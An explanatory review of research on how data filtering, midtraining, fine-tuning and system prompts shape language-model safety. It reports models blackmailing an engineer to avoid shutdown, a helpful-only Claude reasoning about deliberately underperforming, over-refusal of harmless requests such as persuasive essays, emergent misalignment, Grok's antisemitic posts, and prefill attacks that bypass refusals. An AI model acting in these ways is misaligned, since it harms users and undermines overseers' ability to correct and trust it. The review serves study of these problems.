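Company research has produced mixed results. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up on the work of Tice and colleagues. According to Baines and colleagues, the effects tended to disappear when the models were trained to reason, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvements.

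Anthropic has had more success. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addressed a failure seen across the industry, in which models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes took drastic steps, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behavior in situations the training hadn't covered, and the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. In tests of a related method, Anthropic found that midtraining followed by fine-tuning beat fine-tuning alone at every amount of fine-tuning data it tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

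These results are compatible if midtraining mainly affects behavior that fine-tuning leaves unspecified. Midtraining would then help when the fine-tuning data agrees with the documents, but even a few contradictory examples would override it. Baines and colleagues lean toward this view, though they ran most experiments only once and expect leading companies to have better methods than the published ones.

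### Missing knowledge and learned dispositions

Removing text about dangerous biology was effective at limiting what models knew about it. *Deep Ignorance* also tested adding documents full of false biology and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. For behavior, however, adding 1% of good examples did far more than removing the 9% of documents that mentioned AI.

A plausible explanation is that a lack of knowledge will stop a model from giving a recipe but won't by itself make the model choose well. A model that has never read about an AI facing shutdown still has to do something when it faces shutdown itself. Tice and colleagues make a similar point about their filtered model, which had seen almost no examples of AI systems making high-stakes choices.

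An old worry about filtering is that a model might need to know about a danger in order to refuse to help with it. Rathi and Radford mention earlier studies in which removing toxic text made it harder to teach models to respond properly to toxic requests. In their own experiments, models filtered to remove medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. The two findings may not conflict, because toxicity is largely a matter of behavior rather than knowledge.

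Filtering and adding text also differ in how much fine-tuning it takes to undo them. Restoring the missing biology knowledge took up to hundreds of millions of tokens, while 164 short examples reversed the preference for the charter. The experiments used different models and measures, so the exact ratio is not very informative, but the difference suggests separate uses for the two methods. Filtering can slow down someone trying to misuse the weights. Adding good examples is more useful to a developer whose own fine-tuning can't cover every situation, but it offers little protection against someone who wants the model to behave badly.

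### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking skills

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported removing dangerous material from the training of a large commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (described in Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company said the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training was scaled up. It traced this to security material in the midtraining text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping general coding tasks.

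Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81.0%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

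K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning than K3, so K3's 33.3% is the wrong baseline for judging the removal. Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal took away 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it is still a capable attacker because it can exploit four out of five of these flaws.

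The small effect likely has two causes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so anything K3 learned about security during pretraining was still in the weights. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the pretraining text from the start. Hacking may also be harder to isolate than weapons biology, because writing an exploit requires reading code, spotting mistakes and testing ideas, skills a model also learns from ordinary programming.

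Moonshot's comparison is a weaker experiment than either of the controlled studies. The company changed the midtraining text and the reinforcement learning together, so nobody can separate the effect of pretraining data from that of fine-tuning. Moonshot ran the test itself, and outsiders can't repeat it because they don't have the version that kept the security material. Maier also points out that Moonshot gave no information on training data or computing, so the two versions may have differed in more than the security material. Still, few companies have published any figures comparing models of this size with and without such a removal.

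Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that would advance the best hacking ability available. It wasn't trying to make the model harmless. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7%. The removal took K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it, which was enough for Moonshot's goal.

### From small models to the largest

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The best evidence that filtering would still work at that size comes from trends among smaller models. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, again as a harmless stand-in, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering had a steadily larger effect as model size increased. When they removed individual tokens, their largest model predicted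 medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did, the equivalent was a thirtieth of the computing.

Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. Filtered models improved with size, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the gap between them grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.071 with filtering and by 0.196 without it. A filter could therefore work as well as these trends predict and still leave a very large model with more dangerous ability than a small unfiltered one.

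The filter's effect also varied widely between viruses. In the largest protein model, most of the loss in predicting viral sequences was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, the loss in predicting the effects of mutations was close to zero. A developer who looked only at the average loss might think the filter had reduced the model's ability on viruses where it had little effect.

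It's also unclear how the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo a filter changes with model size. The larger protein models needed more fine-tuning to recover, even as a share of their pretraining data. In language models, Rathi and Radford had found that this share fell as models grew. If their result holds for the largest models, filtering could become more effective with scale while taking less fine-tuning, relative to pretraining, to reverse.

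There is no clear evidence that dispositions are more stable in larger models. Baines and colleagues found that a few conflicting examples could override midtraining in models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model didn't respond to the midtraining at all, so very small models may be a poor guide to larger ones in either direction.

Dispositions are easier to study in large models than knowledge filters are, because adding text only near the end of pretraining produces most of the effect of adding it throughout. A company can take one nearly finished model, continue training it in two versions, and compare them at a small fraction of the cost of starting over. This method doesn't work for a knowledge filter, because the nearly finished model has already been trained on the text the filter was meant to remove.

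## Fine-tuning: what it adds to a pretrained model and how easily it changes

Most of what fine-tuning adds appears only when a model is answering as an assistant in a chat. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe giving Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally surround a user's message. The model continued the text as if the sentence were part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a purely pretrained model might, and didn't write a poem.

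The second stage, preference training, follows the training on example answers. It often uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the better one. A mistake at this stage can affect every user at once, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flattering.

### Created values or a selected character

Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning does to a model's values. Some think it creates them. Others think the model has already learned to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning selects one and refines it.

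The best evidence for the first view is in *Value Drifts* (2025). Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on either WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, or Alpaca, a public dataset of synthetic instructions and answers. They then asked each model 550 questions on disputed topics and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

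Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat made its answers about immigration 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral, and nearly all of this shift came in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca instead made neutral answers only 1 point more likely and supportive answers 15 points more likely. Both versions started from the same weights, so the fine-tuning data caused the difference.

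Preference training on a standard dataset had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Preference training reshaped the model's stances when they built pairs of answers with clearly different values.

This shows that fine-tuning data can determine which opinions a model expresses. The model may already have learned those opinions during pretraining, though, since pretraining text contains every common view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues leave the question of how much pretraining contributes to future work.

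Marks and colleagues defend the second view. They suggest asking what sort of character would give the answer in each training example. Training on that example should make the assistant more like that character in general. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about a secret goal, and it completed the thought by giving the goal as making paperclips. Paperclip-making is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Anthropic's training probably didn't reward it.

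Measurements of models' internal activity give stronger support. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its training. They had each copy write as a character with some trait, such as evil, and then as one with the opposite trait. A persona vector is the difference between the copy's average internal activity in the two cases. Adding this vector to the activity while the model writes should strengthen the trait.

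Usable trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early vectors to the finished assistant still strengthened the corresponding traits, so fine-tuning had kept something learned in pretraining. The early vectors only roughly matched the later ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction). Humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning weakened the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors mainly at the preference stage.

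Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that "pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". "Only" is too strong, because how evil or sycophantic an assistant is matters a great deal to its users. The experiment shows that the model can represent these characters early on, but not that pretraining determines which one the finished assistant will resemble.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much their model explains. They mention small models that seemed to gain new abilities when fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles, and they warn that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones. They cite Tice and colleagues as showing that bad examples in pretraining make the finished assistant worse, but that experiment did not find this effect.

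The two views are compatible if pretraining supplies the range of characters and fine-tuning data determines where in that range the assistant ends up. If training selects whole characters, as the second view holds, teaching a model one bad habit could also change its behavior in unrelated areas.

### Six thousand examples of insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported this kind of change, which they called emergent misalignment. *Nature* later published the work. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. When they then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, some of its answers praised Nazis or gave malicious advice.

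Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports.

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the answer contains | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary code | Flawed code, no warning | About 20% |
| Secure code | Ordinary code | Sound code | None |
| Educational | Flawed code, for teaching | The same flawed code | None |

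The original GPT-4o also gave no misaligned answers. The secure-code control shows that fine-tuning on these coding requests does not always cause misalignment. The educational control shows that the flawed code alone was not the cause, because its training answers were identical to those in the first dataset. The remaining difference is that in the first dataset, the assistant gives flawed code to someone who wanted working code. Marks and colleagues argue that this is evidence of a malicious or careless character, whereas giving flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

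The controls don't prove that explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving that ability, to test whether the assistant still becomes malicious.

The amount of data also mattered, as models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model.

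Later replications confirmed the effect but found that it varies across models and tests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found more misalignment on all six of its tests, including increases of 23.1 points for deception and 13.4 points on a general alignment test. It also tested open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and cites another group that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to worsen more, though this may only mean that they were more sensitive to any fine-tuning. The 20% figure is therefore specific to one model and one set of questions.

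### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that insecure code was only one of many possible triggers. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned models on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any field led to broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

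In the same experiment, a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, became misaligned to a similar degree as the version with refusal training, so refusal training gave little protection.

To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen the most. They then strengthened or weakened each of these to see which affected behavior, and ten stood out. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

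This supports the view that fine-tuning selects a character, since the team had trained the autoencoder on pretraining text and the feature responded to fictional villains as well as to the misaligned assistant. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addressed a remaining weakness by identifying the relevant activity before any misaligned fine-tuning, so that training couldn't have created it.

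The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. They count these steps as 120 examples, though a summary table in the paper gives 200. Fine-tuning the model instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

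On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors still hadn't fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. Retraining on health advice suppressed the model's generally malicious behavior, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a more serious problem with mixing good examples into the training data. Models trained on a mixture of insecure code and good conversations appeared aligned on standard questions, but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt set up a coding task. Those answers were more common when the mixture contained more insecure code. The pattern appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. A low misalignment score after retraining may therefore mean only that the test didn't resemble the original training.

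### Refusals that depended on the first words

Refusal training is also easy to undo, apparently for a different reason. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma models with and without safety training. On harmful requests, the two versions differed mainly in the first few words of the answer. The safety-trained Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

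Most of the model's safe behavior came from these opening words. Without safety training, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made it start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Pretraining had already made the model likely to keep refusing once its answer began with a refusal. Similarly, if something caused the safety-trained model to start by agreeing, it often continued with harmful content.

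Training had done little to teach the models anything deeper than an opening refusal. People who write example answers don't normally write ones that start to give dangerous help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a half-harmful answer that a grader could penalize.

Qi and colleagues therefore trained models on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, which often made the models more robust. Several later methods have the same aim. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training material. Between the 20th and 100th token of a harmful answer, its models suppressed the harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as the baseline, on a logarithmic scale. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still carry an internal signal of harm well into a harmful answer, even without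 acting on it, and used this signal to restore the refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess the request before answering, so the outcome no longer depends on a refusal phrase.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts the evidence for the models that researchers have tested, but argues that finding a small part of a model responsible for refusals doesn't show that safety as a whole is merely an added filter.

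Recent commercial systems differ widely in how well they resist attacks that supply the opening of the answer. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested several such systems. On one set of harmful requests, the attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time against two Gemini 3 models, but only 3.46% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.19% against GPT-5.2. The low rates may not be due to the weights alone, since the researchers reached these models through the companies' own services. With Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, a separate safety mechanism blocked requests and returned error messages.

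### Later training and distillation in 32 models

In the main part of this study, a team at Huawei compared 32 open-weight models from 13 families. The researchers ran the models without the developers' other safety layers, so the results reflect the weights. They used five sets of harmful requests and 56 ways of disguising them, and counted a response as unsafe if either the answer or the model's written reasoning was harmful.

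Li and colleagues asked whether training a model to reason weakens its refusals. Many developers do this training through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on reasoning written by its R1 model. Li and colleagues compared one of these, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Under one type of attack, 7.9% of harmful requests succeeded against Llama-3.1 and 58.6% against the distilled model. The researchers treat these as figures from before and after distillation, but DeepSeek started from a later release, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the two models may have differed for other reasons too.

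Other cases were less clear. Two models resisted the same type of attack better after distillation, including one that started from a pretrained model that had no refusal training for distillation to remove. In the overall ranking, which uses each model's worst result on each set of requests, the distilled models consistently did worse than the models they came from.

Later training was also sometimes associated with better safety. The three safest models in the study were all reasoning models. One of them, from the Qwen3-Next family, was much safer than another model in that family that had the same pretrained weights but different later training. In the Ministral 3 family, however, the reasoning version was the less safe of the two.

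Li and colleagues say in their summary that later training and distillation "may lead to a systematic degradation" of safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites the study as showing that they do, which is more than the evidence supports. The study mostly compares finished products whose developers used different data, methods and amounts of safety training. Isolating the effect of distillation would require distilling the same model with and without safety examples in the data. The Llama comparison suggests that a model can lose much of its resistance to an attack through training that wasn't meant to affect safety, but researchers would need to test the actual starting model to confirm this.

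### The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5

Deliberate attempts to remove a model's refusals can leave some of that behavior in place. Anthropic ran some of its dangerous-capability tests on a helpful-only version of Mythos 5, after it had "trained away" the model's "behavioral harmlessness safeguards". It then had another Claude model check 2,440 test transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, including 1,700 biology transcripts from the helpful-only version. A researcher reviewed the nine that scored above a low threshold.

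In six of the nine transcripts, the helpful-only version considered in its written reasoning whether to refuse, then decided to do the task. In two others, it wrote that it intended not to try its hardest on the most dangerous part. Anthropic found no case where this clearly made the work worse. These eight transcripts are about 0.5% of the biology sample, but the check could have missed cases where the model held back without writing about it.

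The result shows that a model can stop refusing and still produce reasoning about whether it should refuse, but not where that reasoning comes from. The extra training may not have fully removed the effects of Anthropic's earlier harmlessness training. The reasoning could also come from pretraining text that discusses AI safety, or from the training that gave Claude its general character.

A version that had never had harmlessness training would be a better test. Wang and colleagues experimented with something close to this, a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained without safety data. It still refused in some areas, which suggests that leftover refusal training isn't the whole explanation, although refusals written by other models could have entered the training data unnoticed.

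Anthropic also ran about 1,450 simulated investigations of the helpful-only Mythos 5. Like the original, it very rarely took misaligned actions on its own initiative. The biggest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views, because it would recognize that an AI shouldn't help with a harmful request and then help anyway. Refusing harmful requests and not initiating harmful actions therefore seem to be partly separate results of training. Comparing a model with its helpful-only version mainly measures its refusal of harmful requests.

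### Fine-tuning on a customer's own data

A company that buys access to a model may fine-tune it further, for example on its own customer service conversations. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and *DataShield* (2026) still treats this as an open problem.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why fine-tuning on a company's data can weaken a model's safe behavior. One follows from the work on shallow refusals. If every example in the data begins by helping the customer, training on it makes a helpful opening more likely, perhaps even after a harmful request. Another is that pretraining used far more data than safety training did, so further training tends to pull the model back toward its behavior before safety training. A third is that the best weights for the company's task may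 differ from the best weights for safety.

Harmless data can also contain mistakes. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of correct and subtly incorrect health advice, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. With code, it appeared once 75% were wrong. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% were wrong, before the misalignment test detected anything. A company's old support answers could easily be 5% wrong. However, the errors in these experiments were synthetic and deliberate. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

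The main consequence for a buyer is that the developer's published safety results apply to the model before fine-tuning, which the buyer no longer uses. If the fine-tuned model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's classifiers may still screen its traffic. The product could then keep blocking requests about weapons while becoming more willing to help with fraud or harassment, which those classifiers may not cover. A buyer who tested only the most extreme requests would conclude that nothing had changed.

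The buyer can check whether fine-tuning changed the model's safe behavior by sending it the same harmful and harmless requests before and after. Some requests should resemble the buyer's own data and use its real system prompt, because the misalignment hidden by good examples reappeared only in contexts like the original training. These tests take little work compared with preparing the data.

Several methods try to prevent the damage. *DataShield* measures how far each training example would push the model's internal activity toward compliance, and removes the riskiest examples before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues proposed limiting how much fine-tuning can change the first few words of an answer. A buyer that fine-tunes through a developer's API can screen its own data, but usually has to rely on the developer to change the training method.

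## System prompts: Claude Fable 5 with and without one, and Grok's posts of 2025

Editing the system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but the effect of the edit depends on them, because the model follows the operator's instructions only as far as it was trained to. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe the usual order of priority. The model developer's rules come first and no one else can override them, followed by the instructions of the company building on the model, and then the user's preferences.

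### The same weights in three configurations

Anthropic measured the effect of one system prompt in its June 2026 system card. It tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share their weights, on the API with no system prompt. It then tested Fable 5 on claude.ai, its consumer chat service, with a near-final version of that service's system prompt.

One test measured how often the model avoided giving harmful help when sent single harmful requests in seven languages. A second measured how often it refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. A third used long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's policy experts described a user's personality, aims and tactics, and a Claude model played that user. The tested model passed a conversation only if it responded appropriately throughout.

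| Configuration | Classifiers | System prompt | Harmful requests handled safely | Self-harm conversations handled well | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, API | Off | None | 97.09% | 54% (±14) | 0.03% |
| Fable 5, API | On | None | 96.94% | 58% (±14) | 0.01% |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | On | Yes | 98.51% | 96% (±6) | 0.49% |

Anthropic says its Fable 5 results include the effects of the classifiers and the switch to another model, and it mentions no exception for the API. The first two rows should therefore differ only in those safeguards, and their results differ by amounts within the margins of error. This is expected for the self-harm conversations, because the classifiers that Anthropic added for Fable 5 detect subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, which would rarely come up there.

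The second and third rows differ mainly in the system prompt. With it, the share of self-harm conversations that Fable 5 handled well was 38 percentage points higher. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, Anthropic used about 50 conversations, of which about 21 failed without the prompt and 2 with it. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The prompt also roughly halved the share of single harmful requests that got a harmful answer, from 3.06% to 1.49%.

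Other differences between claude.ai and the API may also have affected the results. Fallback is automatic on claude.ai but not on the API, so a few of the claude.ai answers may have come from Claude Opus 4.8. The claude.ai prompt also mentions reminders that Anthropic may insert into a conversation when a classifier fires or the conversation gets long. When a classifier triggers a reminder, the model receives the classifier's output as additional text. Anthropic doesn't say whether its tests included any reminders.

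The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives a cleaner comparison, because Anthropic ran these tests without its production safeguards. The model handled 60% of the self-harm conversations well on the API and 94% on claude.ai. The rate of harmful answers to single requests fell from 5.33% on the API to 0.47% on claude.ai. The prompt can evidently produce gains this large without the classifiers.

The scores may still overstate what the prompt does for real users. Anthropic's experts read transcripts from its evaluations and edited the prompt before release to correct the faults they found. The same kind of evaluation then produced the 96%. Real people in distress don't follow a specification, and they may bring up things that the simulated users didn't mention and the prompt's writers didn't anticipate.

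The comparison also shows that a product's scores and its model's scores can move in opposite directions. On the API, the self-harm score was 74% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, 61% for Opus 4.8 and 58% for Fable 5. On claude.ai, the same three models scored 82%, 85% and 96%. The decline on the API is just small enough that it could be due to chance, but someone who used only the app would not have seen it. Anthropic left the system prompt out of some earlier self-harm evaluations to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies.

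### The instructions behind the scores

Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for claude.ai and its mobile apps, but not for its coding tool Claude Code or its office tool Cowork, as Willison (2026) pointed out. The Fable 5 prompt of June 9 appears in English on a Russian documentation page, Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic's reviewers found four recurring faults in how Mythos 5 talked about self-harm. It suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker. Clinicians dispute these substitutes, and research hasn't shown that they reduce the urge. It described people's distress as depression when they hadn't used the word. It sometimes agreed with people who wanted to avoid professional help, and it sometimes confirmed that self-harm was an effective way to cope.

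The June prompt contains a specific instruction for three of these faults. It rules out substitutes that cause pain or imitate injury, such as red lines on the skin. It forbids naming a diagnosis that the person hasn't mentioned. If someone describes a bad experience with a crisis service, Claude should acknowledge it without agreeing that all future help will go the same way. Anthropic reports that the first two faults became less frequent on claude.ai and that the third partly improved.

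The prompt reduced the fourth fault, confirming that self-harm works, less than the others. Anthropic said it was considering addressing this fault in training for future models. But the published prompt has no instruction about it as specific as those for the other faults, only general ones against encouraging self-destructive behavior or reinforcing negative emotions. Either Anthropic tried a specific instruction and dropped it because it didn't help, or the prompt never properly addressed the fault.

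The next release gives better evidence. Fable 5.1 still tended to acknowledge that self-harm can bring relief, and this time Anthropic added wording against describing it as effective, even when the user says so first. This only partly solved the problem. A list of banned suggestions is probably easier to follow than a rule about how to sympathize. Fine-tuning has taught the model to respond to distress with empathy, and in accepting someone's feelings it can easily end up accepting what they do about them.

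A prompt can also supply a fact that the weights lack. NEDA, a US eating disorder charity, permanently closed its helpline, but the model may still recommend it when used through the API. The claude.ai prompt names a working helpline instead.

### Costs and exceptions

The claude.ai prompt raised Fable 5's refusals of harmless requests from 0.01% to 0.49%. That is still a low rate, but harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. If 1% of requests on sensitive subjects are harmful, then for every 10,000 such requests, the prompt would prevent between one and two harmful answers and cause about 48 extra refusals. Whether this is a good trade depends on which answers it prevents. Preventing one bad reply to a suicidal user could easily justify making 48 people rephrase a question, but preventing one slightly too detailed answer about a common drug might not.

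The prompt also doesn't help every model in every area. These are the shares of long conversations that Anthropic's models handled appropriately, first on the API and then on claude.ai:

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Child safety | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% to 82% | 92% to 85% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% to 85% | 89% to 96% | Not reported |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% to 90% | 88% to 96% | 91% to 87% |
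| Opus 5 | 69% to 90% | 86% to 99% | 91% to 91% |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% to 94% | 84% to 100% | 90% to 88% |

Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points lower on child safety with a system prompt than without one. The combined margin of error is about 5 points, so the drop is probably real, although one odd result among this many comparisons could be luck. Anthropic doesn't explain it. Each model has its own prompt page, so Sonnet 4.6 may have run with different wording from the newer models, and we can't tell from the table whether the wording or the weights made the difference.

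The prompts had little effect on conversations about elections, in which simulated users sought help with tasks such as misleading voters. All the changes in the last column are within the margins of error. A likely reason is that the prompts don't cover the subject. Fable 5's June prompt has long passages on self-harm and child safety but none on voting or election fraud. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did somewhat worse with its prompt (87% on claude.ai) than without it (93% on the API), according to model summaries that Anthropic (2026) published in October.

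Even a clear instruction may not have the intended effect. Under the June prompt, Claude should treat a request for a persuasive political essay as a request for the best case that the position's defenders would make, and shouldn't decline it as harmful unless the position is very extreme. Yet with the public prompt in place, Fable 5 refused political requests more often than other recent Claude models did, and one-sided persuasive essays were among its main refusals. In most of these cases it gave a partial answer, such as a short outline followed by counterarguments. The prompt also includes an instruction to end such essays with opposing views, and the model may have followed it at the expense of the essay itself.

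### What a developer on the API has to supply

A company that builds a support app on Fable 5 without writing a system prompt gets the model in the second row of the first table, which mishandled about two in five of the self-harm conversations. The classifiers still run, but they don't cover self-harm. The app also lacks the claude.ai instructions on drugs, eating disorders and grooming.

Some of the instructions Claude Fable 5 lacks without a system prompt are policy for a single product. For example, the claude.ai prompt forbids work on malicious code, even for education, and suggests that the model tell users claude.ai doesn't permit it. A firm that trains security staff might reasonably want a different rule, within what the classifiers allow.

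Anthropic encourages API developers to add safeguards comparable to its own. It also warns them about the summaries of the model's reasoning that the API can return. In a small number of child safety tests, the summary contained sensitive material that the final answer had correctly left out. An app that displays these summaries could show such material to users, so Anthropic advises limiting the summaries where minors or people with bad intentions may be present.

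Since the claude.ai prompt is public, a developer could sensibly start by copying the relevant passages, but nobody has measured how they work alongside the developer's own instructions. For example, a companion app might ask the model to be affectionate and keep the user talking, while the claude.ai prompt says that Claude should never encourage people to continue the conversation. The developer would have to remove one of these instructions or test which one the model follows.

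A copied prompt also goes out of date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a version dated November 9, about four months after that model's release. Scores can change as well. In June, Fable 5 handled 96% of the self-harm conversations well on claude.ai. Anthropic's September card gives the model 100% on claude.ai and an unchanged 58% through the API. Refusals of harmless requests on claude.ai rose from 0.49% to 0.59%. Anthropic says that results for older models can vary because of routine changes to its evaluations, but a revised prompt could also produce this pattern.

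### Grok in May and July 2025

On the social network X, users can mention Grok's account and get a public reply. Someone made an unauthorized change to that account's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but didn't publish the wording. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball.

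xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company said it would publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The evidence that the prompt caused the May posts is strong. A single topic suddenly appeared in unrelated conversations and disappeared within hours, much faster than a company could retrain and release a model. The deeper fault was in xAI's procedures, since one person could apparently change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval.

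The July incident is harder to explain. Early that month, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line and temporarily stopped the account's text replies.

On July 12, xAI apologized and gave a different cause. It said an update to the software that feeds the Grok account had brought back old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. They included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and directions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human, and keep the reply engaging. xAI said these lines had led Grok to put engaging replies above its values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread. The company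 removed the old code, restructured the system and published a new prompt. It also said the problem was independent of the underlying language model.

If xAI's account is right, the first failure in July was in the scaffolding, because ordinary software gave the model the wrong text. xAI had begun publishing its prompts after May, but an outsider who read only the current published version could have missed old instructions that another part of the software added.

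### Whether Grok's model was at fault

xAI did have evidence for its claim about the July posts. It said that its ablations of the instructions had identified the lines quoted above as the cause. The timing also fits, since the posts began after the update and xAI reported no change to the weights on that day.

xAI's prompt ablations held the weights fixed, so they could show that Grok behaved badly with certain lines in the prompt and acceptably without them, but not that the weights played no part. To show that the model wasn't at fault, xAI would have had to give the same lines and threads to other models and find that they also praised Hitler. Its statement included no such comparison and gave no rates for the ablations it did run.

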